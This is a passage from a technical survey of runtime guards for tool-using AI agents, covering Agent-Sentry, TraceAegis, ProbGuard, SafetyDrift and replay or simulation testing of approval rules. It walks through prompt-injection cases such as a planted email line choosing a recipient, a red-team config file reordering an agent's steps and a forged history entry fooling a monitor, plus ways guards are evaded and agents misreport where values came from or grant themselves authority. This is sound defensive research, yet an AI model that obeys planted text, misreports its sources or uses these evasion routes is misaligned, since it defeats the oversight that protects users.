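A single label for the whole call would be too coarse. In the legitimate run, the email supplies the text of the summary, as the user wanted. A guard that blocks every call influenced by untrusted text would stop this run, but allowing such calls would also allow the attack. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* that in cases like this, a guard with one trust label per tool must make one of these two errors.

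### Three emails in a provenance graph

Agent-Sentry is a guard that compares each consequential call with earlier runs, using both the order of the calls and the provenance of their arguments. Its graph has a node for the user's request and one for every tool call. An edge leads from each source to the call that uses it, labelled with the name of the argument. (FORGE's graph, by contrast, connects whole events across a team of agents.)

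A third run shows why the graph alone is not enough. The user asks the assistant to send the summary to whoever Dana says is handling the budget, and Dana's email names lee@company.com.

| | Run 1: user names the recipient | Run 2: planted line names the recipient | Run 3: user leaves the choice to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | read_email, send_email | read_email, send_email | read_email, send_email |
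| Source of recipient | User's request | Email | Email |
| Source of body | Email | Email | Email |
| Should the email go out? | Yes | No | Yes |

Provenance distinguishes the first run from the second, but it can't distinguish the second from the third because those two have identical graphs. Agent-Sentry therefore has three layers, and a call reaches a later layer only if the earlier ones can't determine whether to allow it.

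The first layer classifies calls by their structure. One version calculates 17 features of a call, such as the share of its arguments that come from the user's request (half in run 1, none in run 2). Another feature counts how many untrusted sources in a row a value has passed through, which would be two if Dana's email had pointed to a web page that supplied the address. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, then uses these features to classify the call.

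The other version uses 11 handwritten tests that issue warnings or confirmations. In run 2, one test warns that the recipient came from untrusted text and does not appear in the user's request. Another warns if no legitimate run has taken a recipient from an email. If this pair of warnings has occurred only in attacks, it counts as evidence of an attack. If the recordings include a legitimate run like run 3, the second test gives no warning, and the first warning alone does not count as evidence of an attack. Both versions need recordings of attacks to learn from, whereas AgentGuardian needs only normal runs.

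**Known values.** The second layer compares sensitive values, such as recipients and bank account numbers, with a list built from earlier legitimate runs. Lee's address can be on the list if the assistant has properly written to Lee before. The list does not cover free text or amounts of money, which vary too much. In the payment protocol, the list could therefore help confirm the payee, but not whether the payment should be 90 or 900.

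Exact lists have an advantage over looser comparisons. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) tested another guard built from normal runs and found that 18% of attacks using synonyms evaded its continuous limits on arguments, so the guard had to rely on exact lists of sensitive values as its final protection.

The third layer, judgement, is a language model that receives the user's request, the proposed call, the reported provenance and excerpts from the untrusted text. It mainly decides whether a value came from a description or from an instruction aimed at the agent. For example, "Lee is handling the budget this year" is a description the user asked the assistant to rely on, while "Send the summary to this address" is an instruction the user never gave.

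However, an attacker who can forge an email from Dana could avoid giving an instruction by stating that the budget contact is now audit@outside.example. In the third run, the user has asked the assistant to trust that statement, so the judge would have little reason to object.

An earlier version of the judge did not read retrieved text, to keep planted instructions out of its prompt. The current version needs that text to distinguish the second run from the third, so the attacker's words now enter its prompt. Markers identify the retrieved text as data, and the prompt includes an instruction not to obey it.

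### Tests on recorded runs

The developers recorded runs from seven kinds of assistant. Four come from AgentDojo (banking, Slack, travel and office work) and three from the newer benchmark AgentDyn (GitHub, daily life and shopping). They paired each user task with each injection and kept a run only if the agent completed the user's task or carried out the attacker's goal. Every attack in the data therefore succeeded against an unprotected agent.

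For the main set of recordings, they divided the runs into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training the first two layers on the other four. All rewordings of the same user task stayed in the same part, so the guard was never tested on a rewording of a task it had trained on. The published description of this split does not mention grouping attacks by goal in the same way, so some test attacks may have resembled attacks in the training data.

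The headline results are 94.3% of successful injections blocked and 95.1% of benign runs allowed. One of the detailed tables also gives 94.3% for attacks, but 95.4% for benign runs. It covers a test in which the developers fitted the guard to the same benign runs that they later tested it on. The table below compares that result with tests on unseen runs and with two earlier defences, all on a second, smaller set of recordings:

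| Guard | Successful injections blocked | Benign runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry with handwritten tests, fitted to the benign test runs | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Agent-Sentry with handwritten tests, unseen runs | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Agent-Sentry with XGBoost, unseen runs | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% |

The better version's false-block rate rises from about 5% to 13% on unseen runs, while its ability to stop attacks hardly changes. The shopping assistant has the most false blocks, at 27%.

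Progent enforces a handwritten policy for each agent that limits which tools it may call and with which values. The developers fitted Agent-Sentry to the benign test runs for this comparison because whoever writes a Progent policy also knows the benchmark's tools and data in advance. That is true of Progent, but a company that installs a learned guard can't record future requests, so the results on unseen runs better indicate what the company should expect. On unseen runs, Agent-Sentry stopped more attacks than Progent but also blocked more legitimate work.

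The comparison with CaMeL is less even because CaMeL had to complete the tasks itself, using GPT-4o mini, while the other guards checked recordings of tasks that an agent had already completed. A guard that blocked nothing would have scored 100% on the benign recordings. CaMeL had to run live because it has one model plan all the steps from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. It completed none of the three AgentDyn assistants' tasks because its planner couldn't work out all the steps in advance.

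### What each layer adds

On the main set of recordings, the judge alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of benign runs, which is at least as good as the headline results for all three layers together. This suggests the first two layers mainly save time. They also limit how often the judge reads an attacker's text.

The saving is large. The developers estimate the delay by assuming two consequential calls per run and 1.2 seconds for each decision by the judge:

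| Configuration | Calls that reach the judge | Added delay per run |
|---|---|---|
| First two layers only | 0% | under 0.01 s |
| All layers, with XGBoost | 3% | 0.07 s |
| All layers, with handwritten tests | 31% | 0.74 s |
| Judge only | 100% | 2.40 s |

The faster version blocked nearly a third of the unseen benign runs in the smaller set. XGBoost rarely refers a call to the judge, so its mistakes usually go uncorrected. The slower version adds 0.7 seconds but makes fewer than half as many false blocks, which seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent that already takes many seconds to finish a task.

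The judge's results also depend heavily on its prompt. With a simpler prompt, without worked examples or a sequence of questions to answer, the same model blocked only 75.5% of attacks and allowed 82.0% of benign runs. A smaller, older model with that prompt blocked 81.6% and allowed 70.5%. The first two layers may matter more when the judge is weak. In the earlier version of Agent-Sentry, which had only a structural layer and a judge, adding the structural layer cut the share of attacks that got through from 19.0% to 9.5% and raised the share of benign runs allowed from 91.0% to 94.6%. However, that comparison tested the structural layer on runs it had learned from.

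### When the agent misreports a source

Agent-Sentry relies partly on the agent to report where each value came from and whether the agent copied it, derived it from something else or generated it. An agent that has followed a planted instruction may report that an attacker's address came from the user.

Several checks limit the damage. Agent-Sentry searches for the value in the user's request and, regardless of the source the agent reported, in earlier untrusted results. It treats a nonexistent source as hostile. The judge can also receive excerpts from documents that the agent read but did not cite. If the attacker's address appears word for word in Dana's email and nowhere in the request, a false report alone should not hide it.

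Text matching works less well when a model rewrites what it reads. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) describes a web page with instructions for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, reworded in the polished language of an analyst. The report then contains facts from the note but no sentence that a text search could match.

Planted text can also influence an action without supplying any of its argument values. Suppose a user asks for a summary of budget.xlsx, and a comment in the file tells the agent to delete it. The agent calls delete_file with the name budget.xlsx. That name came from the user, so checking its provenance would not reveal that the decision to delete came from the attacker. Agent-Sentry could still catch the call if deletion never followed a summary in its recordings.

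NeuroTaint, a system by Cai and colleagues, tests for such influence by replacing the suspicious text with something neutral and checking whether the agent would still take the action. On the researchers' own set of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted text to sensitive actions, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. However, it analyses runs after they finish, so it cannot stop the deletion.

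Fan and colleagues measured how much their guard, PACT, depends on correct provenance. PACT gives each argument a role. Untrusted text may fill a "content" argument, such as an email's body, but not a "target" argument, such as its recipient. When they supplied the correct provenance, PACT made no errors on 17 scenarios that mixed trusted and untrusted sources. When software inferred provenance for 20 real tools, it was right 77.4% of the time. In a full AgentDojo test with GPT-4o mini, where PACT inferred both roles and provenance, it stopped every attack but reduced the share of tasks completed from 59.8% to 46.4%.

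### New requests that resemble attacks

If no recorded run has let an email choose the recipient, the third run looks like the second, and Agent-Sentry may block it.

Learning from more recorded runs helps the guard recognise benign behaviour, but it also makes some attacks look more normal. The earlier version of Agent-Sentry allowed 79.6% of benign runs and 7.5% of attacks when it learned from half of the available runs, compared with 94.6% and 9.5% when it learned from all of them. Some of the additional legitimate patterns it learned also appeared in attacks, so the guard had to send those patterns to the judge instead of blocking them outright.

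With all the recordings available, about 70% of the Slack runs and 62% of the banking runs followed a pattern that occurred in both legitimate and malicious runs, compared with 27% for travel and 23% for office work. These patterns included the sources of arguments as well as the order of tools, so the structural layer alone could settle fewer than a third of the Slack runs.

The developers propose adding new patterns after each has been classified as legitimate or malicious, automatically or by a person, but they did not build this part. It would also have to deal with contaminated recordings, which can mislead any learned guard.

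### TraceAegis: levels of tools and conditions for using them

Agent-Sentry checks where a value came from, while *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the value makes sense given the earlier steps. TraceAegis needs only the tool calls, with their inputs and outputs, not the agent's prompts or reasoning. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record these calls.

One of their examples is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments suit the patient, and gets a checklist from each recommended department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order:

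- keywords → triage → orthopaedics → psychiatry
- keywords → triage → psychiatry → orthopaedics

TraceAegis first gives each tool a level based on its earliest position in any normal run. Orthopaedics and psychiatry each appear third in one of the runs, so they share a level. If the levels conflict with the order in some other run, the algorithm lowers them until they are consistent. It then splits each run into units with one tool per level, here keywords → triage → orthopaedics and keywords → triage → psychiatry, so the order of the two departments no longer matters.

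Next, a language model writes a rule for each unit. If one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the combined rule lists both symptoms as reasons to go there.

TraceAegis first checks whether a new run contains a unit that never occurred in the normal runs. If the agent contacts orthopaedics before triage, for example, TraceAegis reports wrong order. If the order is familiar, a language model then compares the values with the unit's rule. For example, a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a normal order, but the department doesn't fit the symptom.

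The second check is fairly lenient. Its prompt instructs the model to accept a set of conditions if at least one item resembles one in the rule, and to tolerate extra items. This avoids false alarms when patients describe additional symptoms, but an unusual value could pass alongside a familiar one. Splitting runs into units also discards information about combinations. If an agent may read payroll or contact a supplier, but should never do both in the same run, the two actions may fall in separate units that each look normal.

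### Results on clinic and procurement runs

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from the clinic agent and an agent that submits purchase requests. Each agent has 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs contain new, malicious sequences, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half follow a familiar sequence, but their contents are inconsistent. For example, a supplier audit is sent to the equipment division instead of the services division.

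The comparison below uses DeepSeek-V3, first as a judge of whole runs and then as the model inside TraceAegis. The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy, which together imply a test with 300 normal runs and the following numbers of errors:

| Agent | Method | Abnormal runs missed | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 67 of 300 (22%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Clinic | TraceAegis | 11 of 300 (4%) | 10 of 300 (3%) |
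| Procurement | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 73 of 300 (24%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Procurement | TraceAegis | 20 of 300 (7%) | 21 of 300 (7%) |

TraceAegis missed far fewer abnormal runs, though it raised more false alarms on procurement runs. It caught every new sequence in those runs with all five models tested. Its detection of inconsistent meanings varied much more between models. It missed 20 of 150 with DeepSeek-V3 and 86 of 150 with the smaller Gemma 3.

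The levels mattered more than the rules about meaning. Without the levels, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 flagged about 146 of the 300 normal clinic runs. The model had to summarise long runs that mixed several departments, and in one case it combined gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single confused rule. Without the rules about meaning, TraceAegis flagged about 31 normal runs and missed 25 abnormal ones.

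Both agents follow a fixed workflow, which suits this method. A general assistant would produce many more sequences, and its tools might not fall into clear levels. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) lists TraceAegis's need for labelled templates for each scenario as another drawback.

### Red-team attacks on a company's agent

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on traces from a technology company. The company's internal red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, had targeted an agent the company used in production. The attacks took place in an authorised sandbox. The agent searches software for vulnerabilities in five stages: it collects context, prepares it, analyses code, verifies its findings by examining logs or runtime behaviour, and writes a report.

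In one attack, the red team hid instructions in a configuration file in a code repository. When the agent fetched the file, the instructions changed the agent's local settings so that it wrote the report before verifying the findings. In another, the red team replaced an ordinary link to code with a script that opened an outside connection, and the verification tool ran the script. According to Liu and colleagues, neither attack contained an obviously malicious phrase, so a check of individual messages could easily miss them.

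TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 runs with an altered sequence (94.3%). The 95% confidence interval for the share it missed is about 3% to 11%. TraceAegis also found 14 plainly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

In this test, TraceAegis extracted a usable structure from the gateway logs of an agent that the company had built for real work, with optional steps and several sources of context. The benchmark cannot show this because the researchers designed its clinic and procurement agents themselves, with tidy levels of tools. The attack also followed a plausible route, from a file in a repository to a changed setting and then to a changed sequence, instead of starting with a deliberately wrong answer from a tool.

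But the red team still constructed the attacks, and the published results don't include a false-alarm rate for the company's ordinary runs, so it's unclear how many alerts its staff would have to review each day.

TraceAegis flagged these traces for investigation and did not block any calls. Blocking a call at each alert would not be enough to turn it into a guard, because an alert can come too late. For example, the agent's verification stage is optional, so a report written straight after code analysis may be legitimate. The order is clearly wrong only if verification starts after the report, and by then the agent has already written it.

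## ProbGuard: stopping a run when the estimated risk is too high

An alert that comes before the harm can still come too late to prevent it, as when a car no longer has room to brake. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates how likely a run is to end badly and intervenes when the risk passes a limit. An earlier version was called Pro2Guard.

ProbGuard draws on both families of guards. A person specifies which situations are unsafe, and recorded runs supply the probability of reaching them.

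### From recorded runs to a risk

One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The developer turns this rule into three true-or-false statements: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot has been away for at least ten minutes. Each possible combination of true and false is a state. ProbGuard converts every moment of a recorded run into one of these states and counts how often one state follows another. For instance, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and 31 of those times (17%) it turned the stove on in the next step.

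These frequencies form a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one to another. The probability of the next move depends only on the current state, whatever happened before. ProbGuard estimates the probability of a move from state i to state j as

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of recorded moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of different moves out of i that the developer considers possible. Without the added 1, a possible move that happened not to occur in the recordings would get a probability of zero.

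TLC, the model checker in TraceFix, checks whether any path leads to a forbidden state. ProbGuard uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely the agent is to take such a path.

Suppose that 70% of payment runs go from "payment proposed" to "approval requested", 20% go to "cancelled", and 10% go to "paid without approval", which is the unsafe state. Of the runs that request approval, 5% end unsafely later. The risk at "payment proposed" is then

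0.10 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.135,

and the chance of staying safe is 86.5%. A guard that requires at least 90% intervenes as soon as a run reaches this state. It may stop the run, ask a person or warn the model.

The guard estimates risk for each state, so it treats every run in a state the same way. If it stops them all, it prevents every unapproved payment but also ends the 86.5% of runs that would have stayed safe. If it requires only an 85% chance of staying safe, it lets them all continue. The developer could split the state, for example by whether the payee is new, but each estimate would then be based on fewer recordings.

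For this protocol, a rule on the exact order of steps would work better than prediction, because it could block the unapproved payment itself. Prediction is more useful for preventing a fire or a collision, where there may be no single last step to block.

### Twenty runs or two thousand

The same percentages are much less reliable when they come from a small number of runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which applies reliability engineering to agents, gives a formula for the uncertainty. With the smoothing above, the probability of a move follows a Beta(nᵢⱼ + 1, nᵢ − nᵢⱼ + kᵢ − 1) distribution. For the payment example, this gives:

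| | 20 runs | 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that went straight to an unapproved payment | 2 | 200 |
| Estimated probability of that move | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| 95% interval for that move | 3–29% | 9–11% |
| Estimated total risk | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Approximate 95% interval for the total risk | 7–32% | 12–15% |

With 2,000 runs, the whole interval lies above the permitted risk of 10%, so there is good reason for the guard to intervene. With 20 runs, the true risk could easily be on either side of the limit. Smoothing also has a larger effect, raising the estimate from 13.5% to 16.3%.

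The table treats the 5% risk after an approval request as known, which makes the smaller sample look better than it is. Only about 14 of the 20 runs would reach that state, and there is roughly an even chance that none of those 14 would end unsafely.

Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario. They calculated that guaranteeing an estimate within ten percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household robots. They chose the small sample to test whether the warnings are useful without such a guarantee. The guarantee would cover only sampling error, not errors caused by states that leave out something important, such as whether an earlier approval is still valid.

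### Household robots: fewer unsafe runs, fewer finished tasks

For household tasks, Wang and colleagues used simulated robots controlled by GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard either stopped the run when the chance of staying safe fell below the threshold, or added a warning to the model's prompt. The warning contained the rule at risk, the current state and the move that made the situation dangerous.

The last column below divides the loss in completed tasks by the reduction in unsafe runs:

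| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of unsafe outcomes, but the robots completed only about one task in ten. Stopping runs at random would have lost about 1.5 completed tasks for each unsafe run prevented, so at this setting, using the predictions to choose which runs to stop was only slightly better than choosing at random. This is consistent with the payment example, since a strict threshold stops both safe and unsafe runs once they enter the same state.

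The warning gave a much better trade-off, although it blocks nothing and the model can ignore it. It cut unsafe runs by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks.

Calculating a probability took 430 milliseconds on average. The chain stays fixed while the robot works, so ProbGuard can calculate the risk of every state in advance and look it up when needed. This brought the delay below 50 milliseconds, even with 32 states.

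### Cars: early warnings and false alarms

The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with handwritten control logic and has no language model. Several traffic rules set deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds when a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. ProbGuard handles these by adding a countdown to the state. If the countdown runs out before the car has stopped, the run enters a violation state, and PRISM can calculate the probability of this in advance. In the payment protocol, ProbGuard could use a countdown to estimate the chance that the Approver will miss a deadline.

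ProbGuard predicted the violation in all seven test scenarios. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe runs from six other scenarios, and its average warning came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario. In three of the seven, the warning came less than a second ahead, too late for most interventions.

The longest advance warning in the paper, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 70%. ProbGuard's false-alarm rate on the safe runs was 100% at that threshold, so the length of the warning means little. Even at a threshold of 50%, the rate was 75%.

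Wang and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, which measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. At its 30% threshold, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver did at its most sensitive setting in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. The comparison gives no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it doesn't establish which is better.

Each check took about 100 milliseconds, the length of one Apollo control cycle. Wang and colleagues suggest running a check only once every ten cycles.

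In the robot and driving experiments, ProbGuard controlled a single robot or car that never had to wait for another agent's approval, so neither experiment tests a message protocol between agents. The payment calculation uses the same mathematics, but these experiments don't show how accurate it would be.

### One chain for different kinds of work

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried a similar method on office and technical work, where the main danger was that an agent would read sensitive data and then send something outside the company. Each state describes the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. They recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks.

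With a single chain for all the tasks, agents in a "mild" risk state had a higher chance of a violation within five steps (46%) than agents in a "critical" state (30%). This happened because mild states occurred mostly in communication tasks, which nearly always ended in a violation, while critical states also occurred in safer kinds of work. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each of four kinds of task.

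On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. But violations occurred in all the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs, compared with 3–4% of the technical runs. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would have caught 97% of violations and flagged 12% of safe runs. The monitor's results are about the same, so most of its accuracy may come from identifying the kind of task.

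The violation labels are also rough. The classifier could not read what an agent sent, so an email could count as a leak even if the agent had removed all private data from it.

A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one, but a version that also used the previous state caught the same share of violations with the same false-alarm rate. The two versions will not always perform equally. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends comparing the chain with one that has a longer memory and checking its predictions of how long successful runs take. If the chain fails either test, the developer should split the recordings or redefine the states. In 15 sets of simulated runs that needed a longer memory, the memory comparison detected the problem every time and the run-length check never did.

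### Is agent behaviour regular enough to learn?

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, looked for regularities in twelve public collections of traces from agents that write code, use websites or serve customers. They reduced each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and arranged the runs in a tree, where runs that begin the same way share a path. They then merged all points in the tree that follow the same activity. In the run "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state, which creates a loop between search and edit. Finally, they dropped most moves between states that occurred only once.

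The resulting finite-state machines are small, with 7 to 43 states (one per activity plus a starting state). They permit any sequence in which every adjacent pair of activities has been seen before, so they share the weakness of AgentGuardian's graph of adjacent tool calls.

The agents' behaviour was quite regular. For the coding agent SWE-agent, knowing the last activity halved the uncertainty about the next one, from 2.16 to 1.06 bits.

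Cho and colleagues also built a single machine from the runs of four models on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks. It had a replay fitness of 1.000 on each model's held-out runs, so it allowed essentially every step. But this machine had learned from all four models. A stronger test is to build a machine from one model's runs and replay the other models' runs on it. Those machines allowed an average of 96.2% to 99.0% of the steps, depending on the kind of task. This supports the paper's conclusion that tools and tasks shape the order of steps more than the model does. However, a guard would block a run at its first unfamiliar step, so even a small share of such steps could interrupt many runs.

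A machine can also have perfect fitness because it forbids nothing. One older algorithm in the comparison produced such a machine by merging everything into a single state that allowed any activity at any time. The machines that Cho and colleagues built are stricter, and rejected nearly all random or shuffled sequences. But when the researchers deleted one step from a τ²-bench run, the machines detected the change only 61% to 80% of the time. A skipped approval is a deleted step, and the machine will miss it if the steps before and after it were adjacent in some other run.

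### Predicting which runs will fail

Checking whether a run fitted the machine predicted its success no better than chance. Cho and colleagues predicted success much better from details such as how improbable each step was and how often errors occurred in each state. Their AUROC ranged from 0.774 to 0.941 on eight collections of real runs. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

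Those scores use complete runs, whereas a guard has to decide earlier. In a simulated test on SWE-agent, a monitor raised its alarms after 32% of a run on average. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have caught every failure with almost the same share of correct alarms. Flagging every run also gives a slightly higher F1, which combines these two measures, than the monitor did (0.914 versus 0.904). A much stricter threshold produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

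Most of these collections record whether the agent completed its task, not whether it obeyed the rules. Concordat's experiments on τ-bench included many runs that succeeded despite an unconfirmed change. On the one collection with safety labels, the AUROC was 0.894.

Cho and colleagues also built their own version of ProbGuard and tested it on five collections. Its average AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.817 for their method. Nobody had written descriptions of unsafe situations for those tasks, so this version used only the last activity as its state. The comparison mainly shows how much ProbGuard depends on its specification. *ATLAS* (2026) has a language model propose the states instead, which could save work but makes the risk estimate depend on that model's choices.

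### When the agent, its tools or an attacker changes the probabilities

ProbGuard doesn't update its chain while the agent is in use. Suppose a new model version skips approval in 20% of payment runs instead of 10%, and requests it in 60% instead of 70%. The true risk rises to 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.23, but the guard's estimate stays at 0.135.

What Cho and colleagues learned about failures from one model's runs transferred only partly to other models, even with the same tools and tasks. The average AUROC fell from 0.877 on the model that supplied the training runs to 0.786 on the others, and the worst pair of models scored 0.54, close to chance.

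If a new tool changes only some of the moves, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* shows how to estimate the effect on the final outcome before collecting a full set of new runs. To a first approximation, the effect is the number of times a run visits the changed state, multiplied by the change in risk at each visit. In the example above, each run visits "payment proposed" once, and the change sends another 10% of all runs to a state with a 100% risk instead of one with a 5% risk. The total risk therefore rises by 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. The increase would be larger if the agent returned to that state several times. The developer still has to guess how the new tool will change the probabilities, and the paper tested its methods only on simulated and controlled traces.

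Live data can also correct a bad assumption. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a monitor with a rule that ended long runs. Its developers switched the rule off after finding that 97.4% of tasks with more than 15 steps succeeded.

Relearning from live runs has its own problem, because the guard influences those runs. If ProbGuard's warnings made nearly every payment agent ask for approval, new recordings would contain few unapproved payments. A chain learned from them would give a risk estimate below the limit, and ProbGuard would stop giving the warnings that had kept the risk low. To avoid this, the developer could record which runs received a warning and separately estimate what the risk would be without warnings.

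An attacker can make the estimate wrong for a single run without changing the average. The 5% risk after an approval request was estimated from ordinary runs. If planted text tells the agent to pay without waiting for the answer, and the agent obeys, the risk in that run is close to 100%. The guard would still calculate a 95% chance of safety and let the run continue. Similarly, Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can get past their machine by using only familiar pairs of steps. Recording more normal runs would not help in either case. A separate rule that blocks unapproved payments would work no matter how rare they were in the recordings, and ProbGuard's specification already defines the unsafe state that such a rule needs.

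## How guards are tested on recordings, in sandboxes and in live systems

A rule that blocks unapproved payments works only if the guard has information about which payments somebody has approved. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues found in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) that most recordings of agents under attack lack this information. They tested rules by replay, feeding recorded runs to a monitor without running the agents again.

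### Replaying recorded attacks

The recordings came mainly from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each cause harm through a chain of calls. Each call looks harmless on its own, so a guard that checks one call at a time tends to miss the attack.

The researchers wrote five rules, each requiring an agent to get approval before it takes one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The monitor recognised actions and approvals by words in the tools' names, such as "delete", "transfer" and "confirm".

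The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the STAC chains. They also flagged 36 of 123 legitimate AgentDojo runs (29.3%). STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

The approval half of each rule made almost no difference, because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. The payment rule therefore flagged every transfer, and a list of suspicious tool names would have given the same result. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules together caught 97.4% of successful attacks but flagged 79.2% of legitimate runs.

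STAC's users say more, but they granted permission before the harmful step in only three of the 483 chains. In another chain, the agent called `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`. The monitor counted the first call as approval and raised no alarm, although a tool's name doesn't show who, if anyone, confirmed the deletion.

The τ-bench recordings do contain approvals. Its policy requires confirmation, and the customer gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench has no attack labels, so Kekatos and colleagues suggest a new collection that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks. Future recordings should also include the time of each step. Because the existing ones don't, the researchers could test time limits, such as an authorisation that expires after eight hours, only on logs they had written themselves.

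The monitor did better where the trace held useful history. AgentDojo's banking runs include past transactions, so a narrower rule could flag only transfers to unfamiliar payees:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Legitimate runs flagged | Flags removed by one planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% | – |
| Flag transfers to payees not in earlier data | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
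| Same, but trust only data from a lookup the agent made | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The false-alarm figures come from only 25 legitimate runs, but across 700 legitimate runs from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

The last column covers attacks that plant a line formatted like an entry in the account history. With the original rule, the monitor then usually treats the attacker's account as familiar. The repaired rule ignores the line because it isn't the result of a lookup. The two versions give identical results on ordinary recordings, so distinguishing them requires a test in which the attacker targets the monitor itself.

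Replay is safe and repeatable and takes few resources, but the recorded run continues unchanged even where a guard would have blocked an action. Suppose a recorded agent pays without approval and then emails a receipt. If a guard had stopped the payment, the agent might have asked for approval and finished the task, or found another tool that moves money. The 29.3% therefore doesn't measure the share of legitimate tasks that would fail, nor does the 70.1% measure the share of attacks that a guard would prevent. In Concordat's live tests, some agents that couldn't make a change handed the customer to a human, which nobody could have predicted from recordings of unguarded agents.

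The timing of the flags is also hard to interpret. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, the monitor raised its first flag before the final harmful call, but a rule that flags every transfer may have flagged part of the user's own task rather than the attack.

### A simulated evacuation with three checks

In a closed-loop simulation, the agent receives the guard's refusal and chooses what to do next. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) used this kind of simulation to test a guard for an agent that arranges wartime medical evacuations (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*).

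In the main example, the agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list's free text to mention ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each step is acceptable alone, but an aircraft under that marking must not carry ammunition across the line. The guard therefore combines checks on location, the history of permissions and deadlines, and the meaning of text. It tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and carries out the action only if the result passes.

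The researchers wrote nine attacks and nine harmless runs. All nine attacks succeeded without a guard. Seven succeeded with any single check, and three to five with any pair. With all three checks in the strict setting, which also blocks when the text check is inconclusive, no attack succeeded and the guard blocked no harmless runs. A milder setting, which refers inconclusive cases to a person, left one attack unblocked.

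Zero missed attacks out of nine is weak evidence on its own, because the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0% to 30%. A second scenario about military supplies gave identical results, but its attacks copied the structure of the first nine, so they don't double the sample. A larger test used 400 generated variants per scenario, with different distances, deadlines and permissions. The guard again made no errors, which narrows the intervals to 0–1.8% for missed attacks and 0–2.0% for false blocks.

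Those narrower intervals apply only to variations on seven kinds of attack, all designed by the people who wrote the rules. The text check searches for a fixed list of words, so an attacker could get past it by using other words for the ammunition.

The guard also needed more than one attempt to reach its perfect score. The generated variants exposed a bug that made it refuse all 33 legitimate requests to open a certain data channel, because it was looking up permissions under the wrong name. The handwritten attack on that channel involved no permission, so it could not reveal the bug. Later probes found three tools that could put a casualty's record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check. The agent could also grant itself the authority the guard required. The researchers fixed these faults and reran everything, but they don't claim to have found every fault.

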